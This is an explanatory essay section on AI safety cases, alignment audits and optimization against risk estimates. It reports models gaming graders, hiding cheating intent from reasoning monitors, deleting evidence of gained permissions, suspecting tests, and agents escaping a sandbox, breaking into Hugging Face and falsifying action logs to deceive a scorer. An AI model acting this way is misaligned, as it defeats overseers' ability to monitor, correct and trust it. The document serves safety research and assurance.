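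Natural language autoencoders did better than sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and under 3% of the time without them. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive behind all the habits.

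The best result came mostly from reading transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A human auditor with an automated assistant distinguished all three from two benign models within two hours. The assistant alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary of about 2,100 transcripts left out the most incriminating ones.

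### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's audits in 2026 used internal evidence mostly to find and explain problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it assumed the user was a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An early version of Mythos Preview gained permissions it should not have had and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

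Evidence from a model's internals also affects how far behavioural tests can be trusted. In a test for destructive actions in coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of runs that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was below 1% for real conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of being tested in another model, apparently Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. According to allthings.how, the company had not fully resolved this finding before release. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive.

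These findings informed the assessments but did not decide them. Anthropic says it looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are still more confident than the methods justify. One reason is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness, since they start as copies of the model they describe.

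### What finding nothing is worth

Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but an audit that finds none is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. If an audit detects a fraction d of unsafe models and never flags a safe one, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − d) in favour of safety. The table applies this ratio to the earlier 3% risk, using detection rates from the audits above and from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

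| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Likelihood ratio | 3% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Natural language autoencoders, no training data | 1.2 | 2.6% |
| 22% | Average over tools, hardest AuditBench models | 1.3 | 2.4% |
| 58% | Best tool, all AuditBench models | 2.4 | 1.3% |
| 70% | Anthropic's agent, 7 of 10 | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| 97% | Needed for the 0.1% threshold | 33 | 0.1% |

The human auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor with a true detection rate of only 37% would also catch all three about 5% of the time. With a 37% detection rate, a clean result lowers the risk only to 1.9%.

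The table also leaves out false alarms, which is generous. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave a blind auditor answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. Under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor concluded only 8% of the time that nothing was hidden. Under two other prompts, it did so about half the time. If an audit clears half of all safe models and 42% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 0.5/0.42, or 1.2, and a clean result lowers the risk only to 2.5%.

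The AuditBench rates also differ somewhat from detection rates. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses at what it was. An auditor of a new model does not know whether there is anything to find, but might become suspicious without identifying the behaviour.

Repeating an audit helps only if its misses are random. Sixteen independent audits, each with a 15% detection rate, would all miss a mechanism only 7% of the time. But in AuditBench, none of the tools that used model internals helped to find one of the behaviours, flattery reserved for Anthropic researchers. If an average detection rate of 22% means that auditors always find the behaviour in 22% of the models and never in the rest, repetition adds nothing.

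### Why planted cases may be easier

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, with the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences in activations revealed each model's purpose. The paper calls these signals artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and would leave weaker, more scattered traces. A behaviour that arose during ordinary training would therefore probably be harder to find this way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

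A planted behaviour may also differ in kind from the deception a detector needs to catch. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system acts because of what it expects others to believe, from reflexes. A stick insect's camouflage, for example, fools predators without any intent. A model that has learned to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be closer to a reflex, and a detector that recognises this behaviour might miss a model that deceives strategically.

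Some naturally arising deception could be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it, whereas a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it in its written reasoning. If audits detected 29% of natural deception, half the best AuditBench rate, a clean audit would lower a 3% risk to 2.1%. Measuring the true rate would require models that researchers confidently know to be strategically deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have them.

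## The objection that optimization finds what an approximation misses

A derivation can be accurate for nearly every network and still be wrong about the one a developer deploys, because nobody picks that network at random. The objection has three premises. First, the derivation underestimates the failure rate of some networks. Second, some process searches among networks, or among a model's possible actions, and favours the cases that the derivation wrongly approves. Third, the search is strong enough to reach those cases. If all three are true, a good record on typical networks gives little assurance about the deployed one.

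Tegmark and Omohundro hold the strongest version of this objection, in which a hostile AI system searches for what the approximation misses. Search also happens without hostility, when developers choose among models or when gradient descent trains a model against the estimate.

Optimizing for a low risk estimate doesn't always favour models whose harmful behaviour the derivation misses, because a safe model also gets a low estimate. It favours them only if they are easier to find than safe models, or if the harmful behaviour brings some other advantage.

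### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally safe models and picks the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 3.2σ too low. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

A factor of ten is a natural unit for errors in failure rates. Suppose every model fails on one input in a million and σ is one factor of ten.

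| Models to choose from | How much better the winner looks than it is | Winner's estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1 in 7 million |
| 30 | 2.0σ | 1 in 110 million |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 1 million | 4.9σ | 1 in 73 billion |

A single model would have about a 0.13% chance of appearing to meet a target of one in a billion. With 1,000 models, the chance that at least one appears to meet it is 74%.

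The curse is weaker when the options differ more in value. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 paper gives an average disappointment of 0.85σ if the options are equally good, 0.54σ if neighbouring options are 1σ apart, and 0.07σ if they are 3σ apart. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22σ because of an error in the simulation.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for the general case, in which a system proposes K changes, measures each one and keeps the best. On average, the winner's measured value exceeds its true value by

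(1 − h²) · s · κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. If the 1,000 models' true failure rates also vary by about a factor of ten, h² is ½ and the overstatement is 2.3σ. The chosen model appears to fail once in 38 billion inputs but really fails about once in 200 million. It is still about 200 times safer than the average model, so choosing it was worthwhile, but the estimate exaggerates its safety by another factor of 200.

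Even with one candidate, a developer who deploys only when the estimate looks good will, on average, get a system that is worse than estimated. The same paper considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with an error of standard deviation e. When such a change passes, its measured effect is on average 1.53e better than its true effect.

When the errors come from sampling, people can shrink the winning score or test the winner again on new data. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies how to correct scores when ranking language models. In one simulation, two models have true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. Chance makes the higher scorer look about 1.2 points better than it is, more than twice the real gap. Correcting the scores reduces this inflation, although nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

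Repeating a derivation does not reveal its errors, because the same weights and formula give the same answer. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a predictive model is accurate on average, its data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the evaluators check the result on separate data. The treatment the model recommends still achieves nothing, because the model has the wrong form and the optimizer picks a treatment where the data are sparse. To correct such an error, the developer needs a second estimate that rests on different assumptions.

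### Training against the estimate

Someone who chooses among 1,000 finished models can exploit only the errors that those models happen to trigger, while a search that generates new candidates can exploit many more. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this for aircraft wings in *WingBench*. A neural network predicts a wing's performance in about a second, while a full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. In one setup, a search algorithm tried thousands of designs on the network, and the researchers then simulated the 32 with the best predicted performance.

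None of those simulations gave a valid result at low load, while 26% did at medium load and 37% did at high load. The network had learned only from simulations that worked, so it often predicted strong performance for wings the simulator could not handle. When the search used simulation results to choose later proposals, the success rate rose to 77% at medium and high load, but only to 4% at low load.

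Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail. On ordinary wings, the classifiers ranked a failing wing as riskier than a working one 65% to 71% of the time. On wings that the optimizers proposed, they did so 41% to 75% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A safety monitor tested only on ordinary models could lose its accuracy in the same way once training starts to optimize against it.

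The failed simulations don't show that the wings would fly badly. With a finer setting, the software could process 605 of 1,913 wings that it could not process before. Among the wings that received a score, those the fast network rated highest did slightly better than those found with feedback.

Simulated agents exploit errors in the same way. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a virtual world, and some learned to launch themselves into the air by pushing a ramp against a wall at the right angle. The physics engine was adequate for ordinary movement, but nobody had checked how it handled this maneuver.

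Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and each input changes by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 1. If somebody matches every sign to its weight, the sum moves by 100. An approximation that relies on small errors cancelling is therefore reasonable for random changes but off by a factor of 100 for optimized ones.

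These examples matter for derivations because the Alignment Research Center plans to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, then adjust the model's weights until the estimate is acceptably low. The Center accepts that the estimator would have to remain accurate under this optimization.

Suppose a model cheats whenever two internal features, A and B, are active together, and cheating earns reward on its tasks. The estimator has no information about how A and B are related, so it estimates the frequency of cheating by multiplying their frequencies. Training rewards high scores and penalises a high estimate. It can produce both high scores and a low estimate by making each feature active only when the other is, since the model then cheats more often than the estimate indicates.

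| | Frequency of A and of B | Estimated cheating | True cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After training | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The estimate has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but the model cheats as often as before. If training had made both features rarer while keeping them unrelated, the cheating would have fallen along with the estimate, and the model would have lost the reward that cheating earns.

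Something similar happened with monitors in 2025, when OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down.

Ordinary training can also reward behaviour that a check misses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Attempts to find hidden files and grading code became more common during one training run, and the training reinforced them.

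### Models that reason about how people judge them

That training run contributed to the model responsible for most of a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Without being told to, they found a way to use a service that supplies software packages as a message board, reached the internet through it, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

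Many of these agents had tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out the hidden codes by a shortcut, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained that way.

The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concludes that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents worked out how to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small tests. None of these efforts improved the agents' results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the code.

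The incident is strong evidence that current models look for gaps in how people judge them and can find gaps their developers have missed. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked. The agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. They also shared their discoveries, so hundreds of agents could use a flaw that one had found.

METR's evidence that models are hiding their aims from the people who study them is much weaker. The agents it saw discussing altering their records planned to fool the automated scorer, not humans, and they wrote these plans openly in their reasoning. Some agents refused to take part. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and it relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though it says these tools are often unreliable.

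The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses for customers and was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. It reports that its production setup can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

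No agent in these examples was trying to defeat a derivation from its weights, which would be harder than fooling a scorer. A model can choose its actions but not its weights, and a derivation is supposed to cover whatever the weights would make it do, including any reasoning about tests. Anthropic's finding that a model suspected a test in 16% of runs is therefore a bigger problem for behavioural tests than for derivations. A model could still defeat a derivation by choosing harmful actions that the catastrophe test C does not recognise, or by behaving in training in ways that influence its weights.

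### Programs that hide what they do

Cryptography suggests a more basic limit on reading a program's behaviour from its code. A program could behave normally unless the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a number stored in the program. A reader can see the comparison but cannot work out which input would trigger it. The chance that a random input does so is correctly estimated at about 10⁻⁷⁷, but somebody who knows the trigger could use it deliberately.

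In this case the reader at least knows there is something to worry about, but a stronger technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, would hide the comparison too. It rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. The Center's Mike Winer writes that most cryptographers believe this is possible for any algorithm, including the one inside a neural network. He concludes that an efficient reader of the rewritten code would learn nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. An estimator that reads only the finished weights would then do no better than running the network, and would miss any failure too rare for tests to find.

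The argument shows that some networks could be unreadable, but not that training produces them. Known methods of obfuscation make programs enormously larger and slower, whereas training has a limited number of weights and tends to use them for whatever reduces the loss. Nobody has described how gradient descent could arrive at such a scheme. Obfuscation is more plausible if a capable system deliberately writes code or trains another model, or if a person tampers with the weights.

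The Center's answer is to watch training as it happens, because someone who sees a program before and during its scrambling does not have to unscramble it. In one version of the matching sampling principle, the program that builds the explanation gets the same random seed as the training run, so it can retrace how each piece of structure entered the weights.

This answer works only for people who have the whole history of a model, which a company that downloads finished weights lacks. The principle is also only a claim that a suitable explaining program exists for each training method, and it includes no general way to find one.

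People also have to understand the significance of what they see. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed.

### Keeping the estimate out of training

Developers could keep gradient descent from searching for what the estimate misses by never training against the estimate. METR found a hint that this helps. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR is unsure why, but suggests one reason may be that OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning.

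The developer can also optimize against the derivation by retraining a model until it passes. The earlier derivation gives a "safe" result for 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a single "safe" result reduces a 3% risk to about 0.65%. Suppose instead that the developer retrains a model each time it fails, for up to five attempts in total. If retraining leaves an unsafe model unsafe and the results are independent, 67% of unsafe models eventually pass, along with almost all safe ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.5, and the risk falls only to 2.0%. Anyone who reads a "safe" result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

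A developer that keeps a check out of training can't use it to correct the model. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task, and it rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. These changes may well reduce cheating, but the more checks a developer trains against, the fewer remain that can give independent evidence about the resulting model.

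### Bounds, defaults and proofs

No amount of search can make a conservative approximation, one that errs only on the safe side, underestimate the risk. In the cheating model, two features can't be active together more often than the rarer of them is active. If the estimator used this bound instead of multiplying the features' frequencies, it would put the cheating rate at 1 in 100 before training, a hundred times too high, and at 1 in 10,000 afterwards, which is exactly right. Training can lower the bound only by making at least one of the features rarer, and the cheating rate can never exceed the bound.

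A drawback is that the bound is loose. To show that the model cheats on fewer than one input in a billion, the developer would need a feature that is active less than once in a billion inputs. The bound also has to hold for every network the search could reach. The QLD method tended to overestimate the probability of rare outputs, but it has no proof that this holds for every such network, so training against it might produce one where it underestimates that probability.

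The Center forbids assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. This rule protects against a model that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere. Winer describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. He adds that analysing one neuron at a time would fail, because deception would lie in how the parts interact.

However, an estimator that doesn't extrapolate from tests to unseen cases still needs a default assumption about them, such as independence, and training can make that assumption false. In the cheating example, the estimator failed because it had no information that A and B had become linked, even though it never extrapolated from tests. The rule guards against misleading behaviour in tests, but the developer still needs to monitor training for new links.

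Critics of the objection can also point out that a search can exploit the assumptions of a proof, as the random changes to IronFleet's code exploited the gap in its specification. In the July incident, someone might have proved that the sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet. Such a proof could have been true without stopping the agents, because they went through the package service, which had internet access for its normal work.

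Proof still has an important advantage. A search might find an error in any step of a non-rigorous derivation, but with a proof it could find one only in the assumptions, the specification or the checker, which people can list and examine one by one.

### Whether a safe system is an adversary

Another reply is that treating the system as an opponent assumes that it is unsafe. A safe system has no reason to look for errors in the derivation, so those errors should be no worse for it than for any other system. This is correct and a good reason not to reject a derivation just because an imaginary attacker could defeat it. But the reply does not apply to gradient descent or to developers who pick the best of many models, since both can exploit errors in the derivation even if the system has no aims.

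The reply also leaves out unsafe systems, and how much a "safe" result reduces the risk depends on how often the derivation approves them. Suppose half of them are merely careless, and the derivation approves 20% of these. The other half hide their failures, and it approves them all. The derivation then approves 60% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones, so a "safe" result reduces a 3% risk to 1.9%. If every unsafe system were merely careless, the same result would reduce it to 0.65%. The derivation's value therefore depends heavily on how likely training is to produce deceptive models, and the earlier estimates of that likelihood vary widely.

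## What weight a non-rigorous derivation can carry in a safety case

A derivation doesn't have to support the whole claim that a system is safe, because developers can combine it with tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in AI safety cases into four types, each of which has a step that nobody has proved.

| Type | Claim about the AI system | The robber | Unproved step |
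|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | is an infant | Tests reveal everything the model can do |
| Control | It couldn't cause one under the safeguards in place | is in jail | Testers find the attacks that the model would find |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | doesn't steal | Good behaviour in tests continues in use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | can't get at the diamond, according to the head of security | The advisers are trustworthy |

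Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as AI systems become more capable.

For an inability argument, testers list ways a model could cause a catastrophe and design safe substitute tasks, such as answering basic questions about biological weapons. They then train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. This assumes that the training brings out any ability the model has, and Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't understand this assumption well. The model might be able to do a task by a method that the demonstrations don't show, and an advanced model might resist the training. A margin helps because, if a model fails even much easier versions of a task, testers can underestimate it considerably and still be right that it is harmless.

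For a control argument, testers assume that the model tries its best to cause a catastrophe, and they measure how often it succeeds and how often the safeguards catch it. Suppose the developer shuts everything down after catching one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught))

If attempts are independent, and each succeeds 2% of the time, gets caught 38% of the time and otherwise fails unnoticed, the model has a 5% chance of succeeding before it is caught. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could learn from its unnoticed failures. If the first one raises its chance of success on each later attempt to 10%, the total rises to 14.5%. They suggest letting the model practise before testers measure its success rate, so that the estimate relies on a measurement instead of the assumption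 of independence.

Inability and control arguments both work only if the model's abilities stay below some level. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects both to fail eventually. For example, once a model can manipulate people as well as human experts can, testers will struggle to show that their own attempts are an upper limit on what it could do. Developers would then have to argue from the model's training or its learned goals, where most of the evidence is non-rigorous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that there are no well-established methods for making these arguments, and that the stakes will probably be higher by the time developers need them.

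Clymer and colleagues also rate individual arguments. A "strong" argument could bring the risk below the acceptable level on its own, and a "moderate" one could do so only together with others of similar strength.

| Argument | How soon people could use it | Greatest strength | Use for very capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | moderate to strong | strong | weak |
| Predicting how training generalizes | strong | moderate | moderate |
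| Finding no deceptive reasoning inside the model | weak to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Formal proof | weak | strong | strong |

These ratings are judgements from 2024, not measurements. Predictions about generalization get only a moderate rating because researchers have to extend patterns from models whose behaviour they can check to models whose behaviour they can't. For example, they could test how thoroughly training removes reasoning that a task doesn't need, but a model that was really scheming might respond differently to training. Formal proof gets the highest rating for strength, although Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property whose proof would establish trustworthiness.

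### The critics at York

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without most of its method. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because they have found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because test flights didn't crash. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

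Feakins and colleagues would have developers start by identifying hazards, then assess, control and monitor each one and state how much risk is acceptable. If the hazard is that a model could help with biological weapons, developers could change the training to limit that ability and also test the finished model for it. Before building a new kind of model, managers could consider whether its written reasoning would be harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

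Non-rigorous derivations are well suited to choosing between training methods. A prediction about what a method will produce is most useful while the developer can still choose another. If two methods cost the same and theory suggests that one is less likely to produce hidden aims, the developer loses little by choosing it, even if the theory is wrong.

The comparison with aircraft has a weakness. Engineers learned which design decisions make an engine safer by testing engines until they broke, but nobody has comparable knowledge about which training decisions prevent hidden aims. A developer could therefore document careful decisions throughout training without showing that any of them prevented hidden aims.

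Another dispute is over whether outside experts should write a "risk case" against every safety case, so that regulators hear both sides. Clymer and colleagues recommend this. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using risk cases alongside safety cases would work badly.

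### Choosing what to test

The least demanding use of a derivation is to decide where to look for failures. Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, and all the failures come from a class that makes up one request in 1,000. A thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. If a theory of generalization correctly identifies the class, a thousand tests within it will almost certainly find one, since the model fails on one in a hundred of those requests.

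To guide a search for failures, a theory only has to point to the right class of inputs more often than a random guess would. A failure found this way is evidence whether or not the theory is sound. The earlier measure of a prompt's distance from the training data could guide such a search.

How strongly a clean result supports safety depends heavily on the theory. If the theory points to the right class only half the time, finding no failures has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which lowers a 3% risk to 1.5%. More tests in the same class would not lower the risk further, because the remaining doubt is about whether it is the right class.

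### Carrying a test result over to new conditions

A safety case relies more on a derivation when developers use it to explain why a test result should hold in conditions they haven't tested. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in one of every 10,000 test runs, each ten steps long, and customers will use it for tasks of 1,000 steps. If the chance of a violation is the same at every step, about 1% of the long runs will contain one. If the chance instead grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, perhaps because the agent tries riskier methods as it meets more obstacles, the same test result implies a violation in about 60% of the long runs.

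The derivation counts as evidence only if developers have checked the assumption that connects the two conditions. Here they could check it by running the agent for 100 steps. In a thousand such runs, they should expect about one violation if the chance of a violation is constant and about nine if it grows. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend lengthening runs gradually during deployment and watching whether violations increase.

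*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in new ways that its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. OpenAI could catch the problem through gradual use because the failures were visible and recoverable. A model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave would show no gradual increase in failures.

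### Supporting a case alongside other arguments

Cutting a 3% risk to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 31. The earlier derivation has one of 4.75, so the other arguments have to supply a further factor of about 6.5. Safeguards that stop 85% of catastrophes would be enough.

The safeguards must not fail for the same reason as the derivation, and they must work against the unsafe systems that the derivation wrongly approved. If those systems are the best at hiding their aims, they may also be the best at evading safeguards, so an 85% success rate against ordinary misbehaving models would overstate the protection. Testers can reduce this doubt by training a model to evade both the derivation and the safeguards, then measuring how often it succeeds.

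### Serving as the only support

If nobody can test a safety claim and no safeguard would contain a failure, the derivation is the claim's only support. The chance that the derivation is unsound, multiplied by the risk if it is, must then be below the acceptable level. There must also be good reason to think that the system lies within the theory's regime of validity and that no search has favoured exceptions to the theory.

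The calculation about igniting the atmosphere came fairly close to meeting these conditions, because its key assumption was conservative and air doesn't adapt in ways that would invalidate the calculation. Current theories of training are much further from meeting them.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A theorem can also leave a gap that only a non-rigorous step can fill. An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as some quantity, such as the amount of training, grows without limit. Suppose two training methods provably drive the share of dishonest answers toward zero, but after n steps the share is 1/√n for one and 1/ln n for the other. After a million steps, the first model is dishonest 0.1% of the time and the second 7.2% of the time. A developer who knows only that the share approaches zero can't tell which kind of method they have.

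In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a safety case sketch that faces this problem. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by producing false results. The company trains the agent by debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge. In idealised versions of debate with perfect players, honesty is the best strategy.

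The safety case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest during use, and the setting tolerates some errors. The last two claims connect the ideal result to a real model. Real training stops short of the limit, so the sketch allows for the agent sometimes being dishonest. The company keeps training the agent during use to stop the errors from growing, and uses it only where a few errors can't do serious harm.

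An average error rate is not enough for this last step. Suppose the agent gives a million answers across 1,000 projects, 0.1% of the answers are dishonest, and sabotaging a project takes 100 dishonest answers. If the 1,000 dishonest answers fall at random, each project gets about one, and sabotage is practically impossible. If the agent chooses where to be dishonest, it can sabotage ten projects with the same error rate. The developer therefore also needs to argue that the errors are spread out, or that continued training would catch a cluster before it did harm.

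The sketch also works only if the agent tries a wide enough range of behaviour during training. Training can reward only what the agent does, so an agent that avoids certain behaviour could keep a dishonest habit however long training lasts.

### One derivation, two claims

The same derivation can be strong enough for one decision and far too weak for another. Suppose a company's model passes 3,000 tests without breaking a rule, which shows with 95% confidence that it breaks rules on fewer than about one request in 1,000. A derivation about its training supports a rate of one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the derivation is unsound, in which case they assume the highest rate the tests allow, about one in 1,000.

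In the first use, the model handles 10,000 refund requests a month, and each broken rule costs the company $50. In the second, it approves 10,000 orders at a company that makes DNA, and each broken rule has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe.

| | Refunds | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| If the derivation is sound | $0.50 a month | 0.01% chance of catastrophe |
| If it is unsound | $500 a month | 9.6% chance of catastrophe |
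| Average, with a 10% chance that it is unsound | about $50 a month | about 1% chance of catastrophe |
| Most that the company accepts | $200 a month | 0.1% chance of catastrophe |

For refunds, the derivation reduces a loss that might be unacceptable to an acceptable one. If the derivation is wrong, the company will see this in its accounts within weeks and can switch the model off after losing a few hundred dollars. For DNA orders, the average risk is ten times the limit, even with the same derivation, tests and model. To meet the limit, the chance that the derivation is unsound would have to be below about 0.9%. As with the one-in-a-billion risk estimate discussed earlier, a more impressive result would hardly help. In the FDA's terms, the derivation has similar influence on both decisions, but a wrong decision about DNA orders has much worse consequences.

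As with the engineering assistant, human review would help more than refining the derivation. If reviewers stopped 95% of the harmful orders, the risk would fall to about 0.05%, which is within the limit. But if a deceptive model chose orders that were hard to recognise as harmful, and reviewers stopped only half of them, the risk would be about 0.5%, five times the limit.

### Whether companies can make a high-assurance case

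A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low, such as below 0.25%. There is a serious argument that AI companies are unlikely to manage this for systems that outperform top human experts, if those systems arrive within a few years. Even if all the early evidence is favourable, with the model behaving well and experiments on similar models showing little tendency to scheme, a careful reviewer might still put the chance of scheming at 3%. Lowering this to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. A control argument that reduced the risk tenfold, which would be hard to achieve for such capable systems, would still leave it at about 0.3%.

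A derivation with a ratio of 4.75 would close the gap if the control argument supplied another factor of 2.6. But that ratio is a judgement, and the reviewer may already have taken the same theory into account when arriving at 3%. The company would also have to show that the most capable governments couldn't steal the model's weights, which no theory of training can address.

The argument is consistent with most of the systems being safe. Perhaps four in five would be, but the developers might be unable to show which ones. A company that stopped until it could tell might wait for years while less careful rivals continued, so it would be tempted to go ahead without a convincing safety case.

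Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement matters less if developers report the risk they find, even when it is above the limit. Anthropic's researchers describe the ideal result of a safety case as a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

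### What developers do now

On 28 September 2026, after the incidents of that summer, OpenAI said that developers should complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

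The guidelines cover how the company trains, contains and monitors models. They include tracking whether models recognise tests, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who didn't help write the safety case writes a dissenting report on it, and the training team has to answer that report. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissenting report is similar to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that an employee writes it rather than an outsider.

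OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after the statement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. This rule gives reviewers a reason to examine each task, but a large number of approvals could also become the paper safety that the York researchers warn about.

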